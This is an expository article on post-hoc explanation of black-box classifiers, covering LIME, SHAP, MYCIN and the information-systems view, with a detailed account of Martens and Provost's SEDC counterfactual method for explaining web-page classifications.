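# Explaining black-box classifiers: LIME, SHAP, and the counterfactual explanations of Martens and Provost

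## Black-box classifiers and what it means to explain one decision

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to tell likely defaulters from likely payers, mail services use them to catch spam, and advertising firms use them to keep advertisements away from objectionable web pages. Machine-learning software builds such a model out of past cases whose class someone already knows, and the resulting formula is often so large or so tangled that nobody, its builders included, can follow how it turns a particular case into a class. A model of this kind goes by the name of black box. (The name also covers a model that might be simple enough but whose owner keeps it hidden.)

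The medical expert system MYCIN already had a component for explaining its decisions in the 1970s. Most methods in use today are narrower and explain a finished classifier's decisions one at a time. The best known are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), which give every input a number for its importance, and counterfactual explanations, which name inputs whose change would have changed the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) developed counterfactual explanations for text, and its case study illustrates the problem well.

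### From features to a score, and from a score to a decision

A model's inputs, such as an applicant's income or the presence of a word on a page, are called its features. Martens and Provost had 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, from a firm that helps advertisers keep their ads off objectionable pages. Each page became a row of 73,730 numbers, one for every word in the firm's vocabulary. The number for a word is higher the more often it appears on the page and lower the more pages contain it. Almost all the numbers in any row are zero, because a page uses only a small fraction of the vocabulary.

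The classifier turns this row into a single number, the score, which stands for how likely the page is to belong to the class of interest. The simplest way to do so is a linear model, which multiplies every feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

The system then compares the score with a threshold. Above it, the page counts as adult and the advertisement stays off.

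Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, distinguish the score, which is a model's prediction, from the decision, which is what the system does with that prediction. A bank's model may estimate the probability that an applicant will default, but the bank may still lend to a fairly risky applicant because the interest rate is high. A request to explain the outcome can therefore mean asking why the model gave that score or why the score fell on one side of the decision threshold. A feature can have a large effect on the score without affecting the decision.

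### Why nobody can simply read the model

A linear model with a handful of features is easy to read because the size of each weight shows how strong a feature's influence is, and the sign shows its direction. A reader can't make sense of 73,730 weights, and listing only the heaviest words works badly. Martens and Provost found that the list would need more than 700 words before it included "porn", and more than 10,000 before it included "xxx". They also took 100 pages that the model had classed as adult and checked how often deleting words from the top of the list would change the class. They had to delete more than the top 2,000 words to change the class of even half the pages. Most pages don't contain the heaviest words, and the model classes different pages as adult for quite different reasons. Some reasons look odd at first, such as the heavy weight on "welcome", which arises because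 so many adult sites open with a page that greets visitors and asks their age.

Non-linear models are worse, since in them the effect of one feature depends on the values of others and there is no single weight to look up. Take the support vector machine (SVM), a popular classifier of the 2000s. In its non-linear form it computes the score by measuring how similar the new case is to each of many stored training cases and adding up those similarities with a weight for each:

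f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

Here k measures similarity, and each αᵢ belongs to a training case. The formula has no number for "income" or "welcome". In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) list random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, as the current equivalents for tabular data, and deep neural networks as the equivalents for images and text.

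People accept this because such models often predict better, though not always. The linear SVM classified 96.2% of Martens and Provost's test web pages correctly, while the non-linear one classified 93.3% correctly.

### Explaining the whole model, or one case

An explanation can be global, covering the model's behaviour over all possible cases, or local, covering a single case. One can build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short decision tree, or train whatever model predicts best and use a separate procedure after training to produce a post-hoc explanation.

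The earlier post-hoc methods were mostly global, and the main one was rule extraction, which looks for a readable model that imitates the black box on all inputs. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that feeds cases to a trained neural network, records its predictions, and grows a decision tree that reproduces them. Martens, Baesens and colleagues (2007), in *Comprehensible Credit Scoring Models Using Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, compared techniques that do the same for SVMs and reported that the extracted rules lost only a small percentage in performance. Global explanations suit credit scoring because regulators want every decision a model might make to be justifiable, often before the bank starts using the model.

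The measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the imitation and the original assign the same class. High fidelity looks easy to reach on small data sets, such as one in the 2007 comparison that describes flowers by four measurements, but not on text. The tree that Martens and Provost extracted from their web-page classifier had 327 nodes, too many to take in, and a fidelity of only 87%. Pruning made the tree smaller but lowered its fidelity further. On the other 13% of pages, the tree and the model assign different classes, so a page's path through the tree cannot be the reason for the model's decision.

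All local methods rest on the hope that a complex model is much simpler to describe in the neighbourhood of one case. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, says that the relationships between features and prediction have no short summary for the model as a whole but may well have one for a single prediction.

An early demonstration came from chemistry. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, with counts of 142 molecular substructures as the features. For each of 4,512 further compounds they then computed the gradient of the predicted probability p, that is, how fast p would rise or fall if one nudged each feature upwards from its present value x₀:

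explanation = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

Nine of ten substructures that chemists know to cause mutations had mostly positive gradients, and all five that counteract them had negative ones. A global ranking could also have found these patterns, but an average over all compounds would have hidden an exception. One of the ten, the epoxide group, had almost no effect in steroids, where nearly all its gradients were just below zero. Toxicologists had established decades earlier that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic.

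Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient can miss a feature that matters. When a case sits in the middle of its class, where the probability peaks, every entry of the gradient is zero, even though the classification may clearly depend on one of the features. This happens because the gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, and it would take a larger change in that feature to noticeably alter the probability.

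### Taking a feature away and watching the score

Most other early methods removed a feature altogether and compared the model's output with and without it. Baehrens and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Suermondt, who in 1992 measured the importance of a piece of evidence in a Bayesian network (a model that links variables by probabilities) by leaving it out and seeing how much the network's conclusions changed. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko applied the idea to several types of trained classifiers in 2008. These methods produce a feature attribution, a list of numbers, one for each feature's contribution to a single prediction.

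Such lists were already available for some classifiers. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier whose formula splits into one term per feature. It puts one *Titanic* passenger's chance of survival at 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female accounts for the increase, while travelling third class and being an adult lower the estimate. But this method works only for naive Bayes. Removing features requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so it is model-agnostic, and a firm can switch to another type of model while its staff keep reading the same kind of explanation.

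There are several ways to remove a feature from a model that expects a value for it. One can retrain the model without the feature, which is slow and requires the training data. One can also put in a neutral value, or average the output over the values that the feature might have taken. Whatever stands in for the missing feature is the baseline, and the choice matters. It is easy for text, because deleting a word sets its value to zero, just as if the page had never contained it. It is harder for income, because an applicant with an income of zero is very different from one whose income is unknown.

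A second difficulty arises even where the baseline is clear. Removing features one at a time fails when they are redundant, as they very often are on web pages. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain this with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two values is 1. If the first value is hidden, the result is still known to be 1, so the first value seems irrelevant. By the same reasoning, the second seems irrelevant too, and nothing is left to account for the result.

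Their remedy is to look at every subset of features, not only those missing a single feature, and average what each feature adds. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value. With both values hidden, the chance that the OR expression is true is three quarters, since three of the four possible pairs make it true. Knowing either value or both raises the chance to one. The gain of a quarter is split evenly, so each value gets an eighth, which is surely more sensible than giving each zero.

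This method takes a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko reduced the computation by sampling subsets at random, and for most of their data sets an explanation took less than a minute on a laptop. For one model with 279 features, it took over an hour. They also doubted that anyone could take in an explanation with a hundred or more features, and the web-page filter had 73,730.

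### One page, eight scores

The methods that followed are easiest to compare on a classifier small enough to check by hand. Take an imaginary filter that flags a page as gambling if its score is at least 0.5, where

score = 0.1 + 0.2 casino + 0.1 bonus + 0.1 welcome + 0.4 casino × bonus

Each word counts as 1 if it is on the page and 0 if it isn't. The last term makes the filter non-linear, so adding "casino" to a page raises the score by 0.2 if "bonus" is absent and by 0.6 if it is present. The page to explain contains all three words and scores 0.9, so the filter flags it.

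| casino | bonus | welcome | score | decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | flag |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | flag |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | pass |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | pass |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | pass |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | pass |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | pass |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | pass |

A model-agnostic method has no access to the filter's five-term formula, so it must treat the filter as a black box and work only from rows like these. The eight rows here describe the filter's behaviour completely, but a real vocabulary allows too many combinations to list, so in practice a method must sample or search.

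LIME explains why the filter flagged this page by fitting a simple model to the filter's scores on altered copies of the page and reporting that model's weights. SHAP divides the difference between the page's score and a baseline score among the three words. Martens and Provost's method finds a set of words that would get the page past the filter if all of them were removed, but not if any one were left in place. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) translates the classifier into a logical form and derives from it a minimal set of features whose present values provably suffice for the decision, whatever the values of the other features. Other researchers would rather not explain a black box, but replace it with a model that people can read.

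## The information systems view: an explanation serves a particular user

Researchers in information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computer systems, hold that the best explanation of the gambling filter's decision depends on who will read it and why. An advertiser whose advertisement was kept off a page wants to know what was wrong with the page. The manager responsible for the filter wants to know how many harmless pages it will block, and the developer wants to know which training data caused its errors. An explanation that satisfies the advertiser may be no use to the developer. This view predates LIME and SHAP and grew out of work on expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s.

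### What physicians wanted from MYCIN

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford, advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. It reasoned with if-then rules that people had written, so its builders could read every step, but they still had to work out what counted as an explanation, and for whom. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984), a retrospective chapter by members of the project, describes how explanation began as a tool for programmers. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed MYCIN's current rule in LISP, a programming language, to help him find errors. At their weekly meetings, the team realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY. A physician could type WHY repeatedly to move up the chain of reasoning to the goal of the whole consultation, and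 use a second command, HOW, to move down its other branches.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program if it can explain its actions. Physicians seemed to agree. In 1980 Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, had 146 physicians rate fifteen possible requirements for a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, with an average of 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45. More than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, but the survey found no differences in these demands between groups of physicians. It recorded only what physicians said they wanted, and didn't test whether they would read explanations or make better decisions with them.

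MYCIN's explanations often disappointed people who asked for them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey's analysis of the program, points out that WHY always meant "which rule needs this piece of information, and what does that rule conclude?" Users meant other things by it. The builders found simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew, what the program knew about the patient, and what had come up earlier.

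Wallis and Shortliffe give a good example in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. A user asks MYCIN whether the antibiotic carbenicillin is used to treat a certain bacterium in the blood. MYCIN answers yes and ranks the drug options, with carbenicillin plus a second antibiotic at the top, but gives no reason for using two drugs. Experts know that the two reinforce each other, but the rule omits this because MYCIN could reach the right prescription without it. The same reply, produced by the same reasoning, is therefore enough for an expert but tells a student only what to prescribe, not why.

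### Trace and justification

A trace is a display of the rules a program applied. A justification gives the reason a rule holds, such as that the two drugs reinforce each other. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that traces help people debug a system but are of limited value to most users.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested three types of explanation on twenty practising auditors. The auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system, accompanied by a trace, a justification, or an account of the system's overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. The study measured persuasion, and its sample was small. Ye and Johnson expect the result to carry over to fields like auditing, where nobody can readily check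 whether a decision was correct. A persuasive reason for a wrong conclusion would also do the most damage in those fields.

Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, complained that ever since MYCIN people had taken the need for explanations for granted, with no theory of why anyone would use them. They drew on theories of learning to build one, which predicts that people's use of explanations depends on their expertise, the type of explanation, and how far they already agree with the system. They also separated four things that an explanation might affect: how people use explanations, what they learn, how they perceive the system, and how well they judge. An explanation could easily improve people's perception of the system without improving their judgment.

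The fullest statement of the position came from Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a review of the experiments up to then, mostly on systems built from hand-written knowledge. They concluded that explanations matter to users in three circumstances:

- The user perceives an anomaly, such as advice that contradicts her own judgement.
- The user wants to learn.
- The user lacks a specific piece of knowledge that she needs to take part in solving the problem.

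People may not bother with explanations outside these circumstances, and even within them they will not use one that takes too much effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommend showing explanations automatically where that isn't intrusive, and otherwise putting them behind a link. The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found signs that a single extra keystroke can affect whether people look at an explanation. Gregor and Benbasat also recommend explaining the case at hand rather than the system in general. This follows from the first circumstance, since someone puzzled by one piece of advice has a question about that advice.

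Gregor and Benbasat take their account of justification from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and the reason the grounds support the claim. In the MYCIN example, the claim is that the patient should get two drugs, and the grounds are that this bacterium is in the blood. The third part is that the drugs reinforce each other. Gregor and Benbasat expect explanations that include this third part to be more persuasive and create more trust.

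For a classifier learned from data, the trace is just arithmetic. The gambling filter's trace for the page is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is above 0.5. This trace is complete and exact, but it gives an advertiser no reason to think that the page is about gambling. Martens and Provost likewise complain that the traces of statistical models in general end in a score, with no justification for it.

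It is less clear that post-hoc methods supply the missing part, the step from the grounds to the claim. An explanation that names "casino" and "bonus" gives the reader the grounds, but she has to make that step herself, using her knowledge that gambling sites offer bonuses. This usually works with words because people know what they mean. Martens and Provost acknowledge that their kind of explanation would be useless if the features meant nothing to people, for instance if a firm had irreversibly scrambled the web addresses in its data for privacy.

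### Three gaps

Justifications are supposed to bring the user round to the system's view, which is desirable only if the system is right. Kayande, De Bruyn and colleagues (2009), in *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, made that condition explicit. (A DSS is a decision support system.) Their framework, as Martens and Provost describe it, relates three things: the user's mental model, which is her own working idea of how the matter in hand behaves; the system's model; and reality. Between them lie three gaps:

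- Gap 1 separates the user's mental model from the system's model.
- Gap 2 separates the system's model from reality.
- Gap 3 separates the user's mental model from reality.

Kayande and colleagues considered repetitive decisions with a lot of data and uncertain outcomes, where people rarely beat a good model consistently. They therefore assumed that Gap 2 is small and Gap 3 is large. They found that users moved their mental models towards the system's model when they got both guidance on how the decisions come about and feedback on how much better they could do by using the model. As Gap 1 shrank, users rated the system more highly.

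The argument depends on the assumption about Gap 2. Suppose an explanation closes Gap 1 completely, so that the user's mental model matches the system exactly. Gap 3, her distance from reality, then equals Gap 2, the system's distance from reality. The explanation has helped her if Gap 2 is smaller than Gap 3 was before, and harmed her if it is larger, however well she understood it and however convincing she found it.

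### Seven gaps, and a blocked advertisement

Martens and Provost found the framework incomplete in two ways. In practice, Kayande and colleagues had used explanations only to change users' thinking. But a model that is generally better than its users will still be wrong in many cases where a user is right, and users who notice such mistakes may stop trusting it. Models learned from data are especially prone to these mistakes because they can pick up biases and chance patterns in the training data. An explanation can expose the flaw so that developers can correct the model. Martens and Provost suspect that this also helps acceptance, since users who help correct a system have more reason to accept it than users who only learn that they were wrong.

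Kayande and colleagues also did not distinguish between kinds of user. Martens and Provost separate users into three roles (customer, manager and developer), and one person may fill more than one. Each role has a gap with reality and a gap with the model, which makes seven gaps when the one between the model and reality is included. For the firm that keeps advertisements off objectionable pages, the roles are as follows.

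| Role | What explanations can teach about web pages | What they can teach about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (the advertiser) | What sort of pages her advertisements might appear on, and so why she needs a filter at all | Why it blocked a particular page |
| Manager | What objectionable content exists, which helps in selling the service | How it decides, before she approves its use or answers a complaint |
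| Developer | Which kinds of page need more training data | Why it made a particular error |

Martens and Provost's case study shows corrections in both directions. The classifier put one harmless page in the adult class because of just two words, "searches" and "airline". Without them, the page's score falls from 0.124 to slightly below the threshold of zero. A manager dealing with a complaint could see at once that the classifier had made a mistake and say so.

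A developer needs to know where such a mistake came from. Martens and Provost examined another harmless page, which was blocked because of seven words that included "investments", "index" and "fund". The most similar training page shared 44 of the blocked page's 57 words, was labelled as adult, and seemed to be a list of links on many topics. The people who labelled it may not have looked at the whole site, or may have seen adult images that a text classifier can't take into account. Either way, the developer would look for a remedy in the training data or the choice of features, which are of little interest to an advertiser.

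On other pages the human labels were wrong. Someone had labelled one page as harmless, but the model classified it as adult because of words that included "prostitution", "massage" and "breasts". The explanation suggests that the firm should correct the label and keep the model's decision.

Explanations that let users correct the model carry a risk that mirrors the one in the three-gap framework. If the user is mistaken, moving the model towards her beliefs moves it away from reality. Martens and Provost mention this risk but do not pursue it. They also mention that reality might move towards the model, because what counts as objectionable is partly a matter of opinion, and a widely used filter could shift that opinion. The seven-gap framework is an argument illustrated by a case. Martens and Provost acknowledge that they did not study whether advertisers, managers or developers judged any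 better after reading the explanations.

### Fit with the recipient, and seven ways to fail

In 2025 Martens and colleagues, including Provost, restated the position for current methods. They list five purposes of an explanation: to increase acceptance of a system, to justify individual decisions, to reveal faulty reasoning in time to correct it, to improve the model and its training, and to help everyone involved learn over the long term. MYCIN's builders had drawn up a similar list four decades earlier (understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion). The recipients now also include regulators, auditors and the people whose data the system uses, and their interests partly compete.

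Martens and colleagues complain that researchers typically pick a definition of a feature's importance, such as the steepest gradient or the largest Shapley value, and develop algorithms to compute it without first asking what the recipient of an explanation is trying to do. Martens and colleagues describe this with a phrase from Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), who warned of "inmates running the asylum".

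Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. This standard would be dangerous on its own, because an explanation that repeats what a doctor already believes fits her mental model even if the classifier reached its output on different grounds. They recognize this danger and describe a doctor who follows flawed advice for this reason. They list unfaithfulness to the model first among seven causes of bad explanations, and illustrate each cause with an invented example from lending.

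| An explanation may be | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | It cites stable employment, which the model doesn't use |
| Irrelevant | It cites every available feature, though most had no effect on this applicant |
| Unstable | Two runs of SHAP with different random seeds pick out different features as important |
| Incoherent | A layperson receives a table of SHAP values as the reason for her refusal |
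| Revealing | "With an income above $3,000 you would have got the loan" discloses the bank's threshold |
| Unnecessary | It lists 100 features to an applicant who needed only another $200 of income |
| Cherry-picked | It cites income, job tenure and loan size, while the bank withholds that a man would have got the loan |

Two of these examples conflict, because an explanation that is good for the applicant can be bad for the bank. Martens and colleagues recommend telling the applicant with the list of 100 features that another $200 of income would have been enough. But she knows her own income, so she can add $200 to find the bank's threshold, which the "revealing" example warns against disclosing.

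### What a designer can do with "it depends"

The information systems view looks weakest as a guide to design. If the quality of an explanation depends on the recipient, the purpose and the context, a designer may reasonably ask what to build and how to tell whether it works.

A developer can test whether an explanation is unfaithful or unstable without knowing who will receive it, using only the model and the explanation method, and can look for cherry-picking by generating other explanations of the same decision. Judging the remaining faults requires knowing the recipient, but that knowledge leads to definite requirements. Martens and Provost started from people who ask about single pages, have little time, and work for firms that use several types of model. They concluded that an explanation should be a small set of words from the page whose removal would change its class, and that the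 search for it should work with any classifier. They left out credit scoring, which calls for a global explanation.

Martens and Provost used a theory of users to design their explanations, but their evaluation did not involve users. They measured the percentage of pages their method could explain, the number of words in an explanation, and the seconds it took to find one. Shorter explanations are easier to read, but all three measures would be the same for an advertiser and a developer.

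In the early 1980s, Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that adapted its explanations to the user's expertise. It could explain how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones through a chain of intermediate causes, each scored for complexity. The user rated her expertise from 1 to 10, and the program showed both ends of the chain and any causes whose complexity lay between her level and two points above it. A user at level 3 read that the glands cause excess calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If she asked for more detail, the program raised the upper limit by two points and added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A user at level 7 could go on to ask how the glands break down bone, and got an answer about cells and signalling molecules.

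A designer can therefore specify precisely how an explanation should depend on the user, but doing so required someone to write the causal chain and score every link by hand. A classifier learned from web pages contains no such chain, so a designer could show fewer words to a novice than to an expert, but could not give the novice a simpler account of the causes.

The most general way to evaluate an explanation is to choose a recipient and a purpose, then measure whether the explanation achieves that purpose. One can count the errors that developers find with and without explanations, or test what users have learned. The purpose has to be chosen first because the same explanation can succeed at one purpose and fail at another. A justification that persuades an auditor to accept a wrong conclusion succeeds if the goal is acceptance, which Ye and Johnson measured, but fails if the goal is to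 reveal errors.

Experiments cannot settle whose purpose should take priority. Martens and colleagues give the example of a card company that tells customers why it flagged their transactions, such as suspiciously round amounts. This helps honest customers understand what happened, but it also shows fraudsters that they should avoid round amounts. Even if a designer could measure both effects exactly, they would still have to decide how much additional fraud to accept in exchange for helping honest customers understand. Martens and colleagues accept that the problem is ill-defined and offer no formula. They favour legal proposals that would require developers to disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance, so that recipients no longer have to discover those risks themselves.

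## Martens and Provost: the smallest evidence whose removal changes the decision

When an advertiser asks why a filter blocked a page, Martens and Provost explain the decision with a few words from that page. In one explanation from their case study, the classifier would not have put the page in the adult class if the page had lacked the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult".

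### The definition

Let D be a document, W the set of different words in it, C the classifier, and c the class that C gives to D. Write D \ E for what is left of the document after someone deletes every occurrence of the words in a set E. Then E is an explanation of the classification if three conditions hold:

- E ⊆ W, so all the words in E occur in the document.
- C(D \ E) ≠ c, so deleting all of them changes the class.
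- C(D \ E′) = c for every proper subset E′ of E, so deleting only some of them does not.

The third condition excludes sets that contain unnecessary words. Deleting "casino" and "welcome" together gets the gambling page past its filter, but so does deleting "casino" alone, so the pair is not an explanation. A set that meets this condition is minimal, but not necessarily the shortest. One page in the case study had a minimal explanation of four words and others of six.

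Such an explanation is correct by construction, since anyone who can run the classifier can delete the words and see the class change. It may still be puzzling or useless to the reader.

### Why not a list of weights

Most earlier local methods returned a feature attribution, with a number for every feature. This works for the data sets in a popular benchmark collection, whose median number of features was 18.5. With a vocabulary of 73,730 words, the list can contain thousands of non-zero numbers, and Martens and Provost doubted that anyone could use it. Showing only the ten largest would be arbitrary, and the reader still couldn't tell whether those ten words were enough to put the page in the adult class, or whether two of them would have been. The 2014 definition determines the length, because the list ends once removing its words changes the decision.

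Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method was also far too slow for so many features. A definition based on deletion suits text better, because the baseline for a missing word is zero.

### Why only the flagged pages

The method explains why a page was put in the class of interest, but not why a page was left out of it. A page goes into the other class by default when the model doesn't find enough evidence for the class of interest. Suppose a page contains "casino" but neither of the other two words that the gambling filter scores. The filter gives it 0.3 and lets it pass. Deleting words can't change that decision, because words can only raise this filter's score. The page passed because "bonus" was missing, and with a real vocabulary, a harmless page lacks countless combinations of words that would have changed its classification.

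Martens and Provost treat this as a different problem, because the person asking usually believes the model has missed a bad page and wants to correct the model. They suggest interactive tools that let users tell the system why the page belongs in the other class, or label more cases for retraining.

### The search, step by step

Trying every set of words is hopeless on all but the shortest documents. A page with 100 different words has more than 75 million sets of five. Martens and Provost therefore wrote SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), which uses the classifier's score to decide where to look next:

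1. Delete each word on its own and run the classifier. Any word whose deletion changes the class is an explanation. Keep the others, with the scores that result.
2. Among the sets that have not changed the class, pick the one whose deletion lowered the score most. Form every set that adds one more word from the page to it.
3. Throw out any new set that contains an explanation already found, since it could not be minimal.
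4. Run the classifier without each remaining set. Record the sets that change the class, and keep the rest as candidates for step 2.
5. Go back to step 2, up to a limit on the number of rounds (30 in the published version).

On the gambling page, deleting "casino" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, and deleting "bonus" lowers it to 0.4. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.5, so SEDC returns {casino} and {bonus} as explanations. Deleting "welcome" lowers the score only to 0.8, so SEDC tries to expand {welcome}. Adding either of the other words produces a set that contains a known explanation, which step 3 discards, and the search ends. "Welcome" appears in neither explanation even though it adds 0.1 to the score.

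The number of classifier runs depends on the length of the page and of the explanation, not on the size of the vocabulary. Martens and Provost work out that, with a linear model, each round tests one set fewer than the last. A five-word explanation on the 100-word page therefore takes 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 = 490 runs.

### A shortest explanation, if the model is linear

In a linear model, each word on the page contributes its weight times its value (βⱼxⱼ) to the score, regardless of the other words. Deleting a set of words therefore lowers the score by the sum of their contributions. SEDC deletes the word with the largest contribution, then the word with the next largest, and so on until deleting the kth word brings the score down to the threshold.

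A shorter explanation would have at most k − 1 words, and no k − 1 words can add up to more than the k − 1 largest contributions. SEDC has already tried deleting the words with those contributions, and the class did not change, so no shorter explanation exists. Martens and Provost prove this first for features that record only whether a word is present, then extend it to word counts and similar values, as long as the value is positive when the word is present and zero when it isn't.

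For example, a page might score 0.75 above the threshold, with four words that contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 to the score. Removing any one word doesn't change the decision, so SEDC tries removing the 0.5 word together with each of the others. Removing it with the 0.4 word lowers the score by 0.9, and removing it with the 0.3 word lowers the score by 0.8. Both drops exceed 0.75, so the page has two explanations of two words each.

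The argument collapses once a word's effect depends on the other words. Imagine another gambling filter, again with a threshold of 0.5:

score = 0.2 + 0.1 bonus + 0.5 (casino or poker)

The last term counts once if the page contains "casino", "poker" or both. A page with all three words scores 0.8. Deleting only "casino" or only "poker" leaves the score unchanged, because the other word is still there. Deleting "bonus" lowers the score to 0.7, so SEDC starts from "bonus", adds "casino" for no gain, then adds "poker" and reaches 0.2. This first explanation, with three words, is neither minimal nor the shortest, because deleting just "casino" and "poker" lowers the score to 0.3, which is enough to change the decision.

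Martens and Provost repair the first fault by checking afterwards whether removing only some of the explanation's words also changes the class. This makes every explanation minimal, although they never saw a case in their experiments that needed it. The second fault is harder to repair, because the shorter explanation may use different words. They tried swapping two words of an explanation for one other word from the page, three for two, and so on. They abandoned this because it shortened fewer than 1% of explanations, by a single word each, and took up to two hours for one explanation. The rarity of improvements is mildly reassuring, but the trial covered at most 5,000 swaps per explanation, so it could have missed much shorter explanations.

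### Results on web pages and news items

Martens and Provost ran SEDC on individual web pages after the extracted tree and the list of highest-weighted words had failed. They allowed at most 30 words in each explanation.

| | Linear SVM | Non-linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average length of the smallest explanation | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
| Average number of smallest explanations per page | 12 | 18 |
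| Average time to the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

SEDC takes longer with the non-linear classifier because the classifier is slow to run and SEDC has to run it repeatedly. Three minutes is too long for a customer on the telephone but bearable for a developer investigating a complaint.

An explanation of fifteen words is short compared with the vocabulary, but it's still a lot to read. Martens and Provost argue that even a few dozen words easily convey why a page was classified as adult. One of their longest examples does include "porn", "hardcore" and "explicit", which make the reason clear. It also includes "you", "these", "if" and "are". The definition requires those words because the model gives them weight and the page would stay in the adult class unless they were deleted too, but they don't help justify the classification to an advertiser.

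The explanations also differed greatly from page to page. Those for 100 pages used 810 different words, and those for a Spanish page were made up of Spanish words. Ranking words by how often they appeared in the explanations gave a better global list than ranking them by the model's weights, because the same number of top words covered more of the pages.

Pages that the linear model wrongly classified as adult were easier to explain than those it correctly classified as adult. SEDC explained 90.3% of the false positives, with an average of 9.2 words in the smallest explanation, compared with 76.0% and 15.3 words for the true positives. This is probably because wrongly flagged pages contain less evidence for the adult class, so removing fewer words brings them below the threshold. The difference is useful because people mostly ask for an explanation when a decision looks wrong to them.

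Explanations were much shorter on a second collection, 20 Newsgroups, which holds about 20,000 news items and 26,214 different words. Martens and Provost trained one classifier for each of seven broad topics. For the linear classifiers, the smallest explanation averaged between 1.8 and 3.1 words, and SEDC found a first explanation in less than a tenth of a second. Explanation length therefore depends heavily on how widely the model's evidence is spread over the words. Many errors were easy to understand. One classifier put a medical item about organ donation under atheism. Deleting "atheist" alone would have prevented this, as would deleting both "god" and "believ" (the collection reduces words to their stems).

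### When no explanation appears

About one flagged web page in six had no explanation of 30 words or fewer. Martens and Provost had not expected this, and they introduced "hyper-explanations" to show users why an explanation is missing or looks odd.

Some flagged pages contain so much evidence that no short explanation exists. On one page, so many words each added a little to the score that no explanation had fewer than 40 words. Another page had many strong words and such a high score that at least 15 words had to be deleted to bring it below the threshold. In such cases, a system can at least show the best partial explanation it has found so far.

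For a page that the model puts in the default class, the hyper-explanation may be that none of the page's words has any weight in the model, or that the only words with weight are evidence for that class. If the page is in fact objectionable, the developer knows where to start correcting the model, for example by extending the vocabulary.

The page may also contain adult words that harmless ones outweigh. SEDC can then run in reverse, looking for words whose deletion would move the page into the adult class. It found an explanation for all 46 adult pages that the model had missed. The model would have classified one of them as adult without the words "watch" and "bikini", perhaps because the training data had too few pages that mix celebrities in bikinis with nudity. On a page that really is harmless, the reverse search gives an unhelpful explanation, such as deleting everything except the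 offensive words.

An explanation can also exist but make no sense. In that case, the hyper-explanation is the most similar training page with the same class. For example, a supposedly adult page of links explained why a page about investments was blocked.

### One page, many explanations

A decision can have a great many correct explanations under this definition. If a page has twenty equally weighted words and falls below the threshold once any ten are removed, every set of ten words is a minimal explanation, and there are 184,756 such sets. SEDC found dozens of explanations for the real web pages and surely missed many more, because Martens and Provost stopped the search once it had found ten or more. This leaves open which explanation the advertiser should see.

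Martens and Provost treat the number of explanations for a page as information about the model. Many explanations suggest that the page's evidence is redundant, so that one word can stand in for another. In one of their examples, a page had three seven-word explanations that shared six words and differed only in the last, which was "ac", "access" or "all". It makes little difference which of these the advertiser reads. They also point out that a developer may want every minimal explanation, while a busy manager may be happy with the first one found.

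This is a good answer for a developer, but it's less convincing for the person affected by the decision. Choosing the shortest explanation still leaves several candidates, since the pages had 12 shortest explanations on average under the linear model. These can differ substantially. {casino} and {bonus} have no words in common, and an advertiser who sees only the first will not learn that the filter flagged the two words in combination. A firm can also choose to show the explanation that suits it, which is the cherry-picking that Martens and colleagues warned of in 2025.

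### Web visits, images and loan applications

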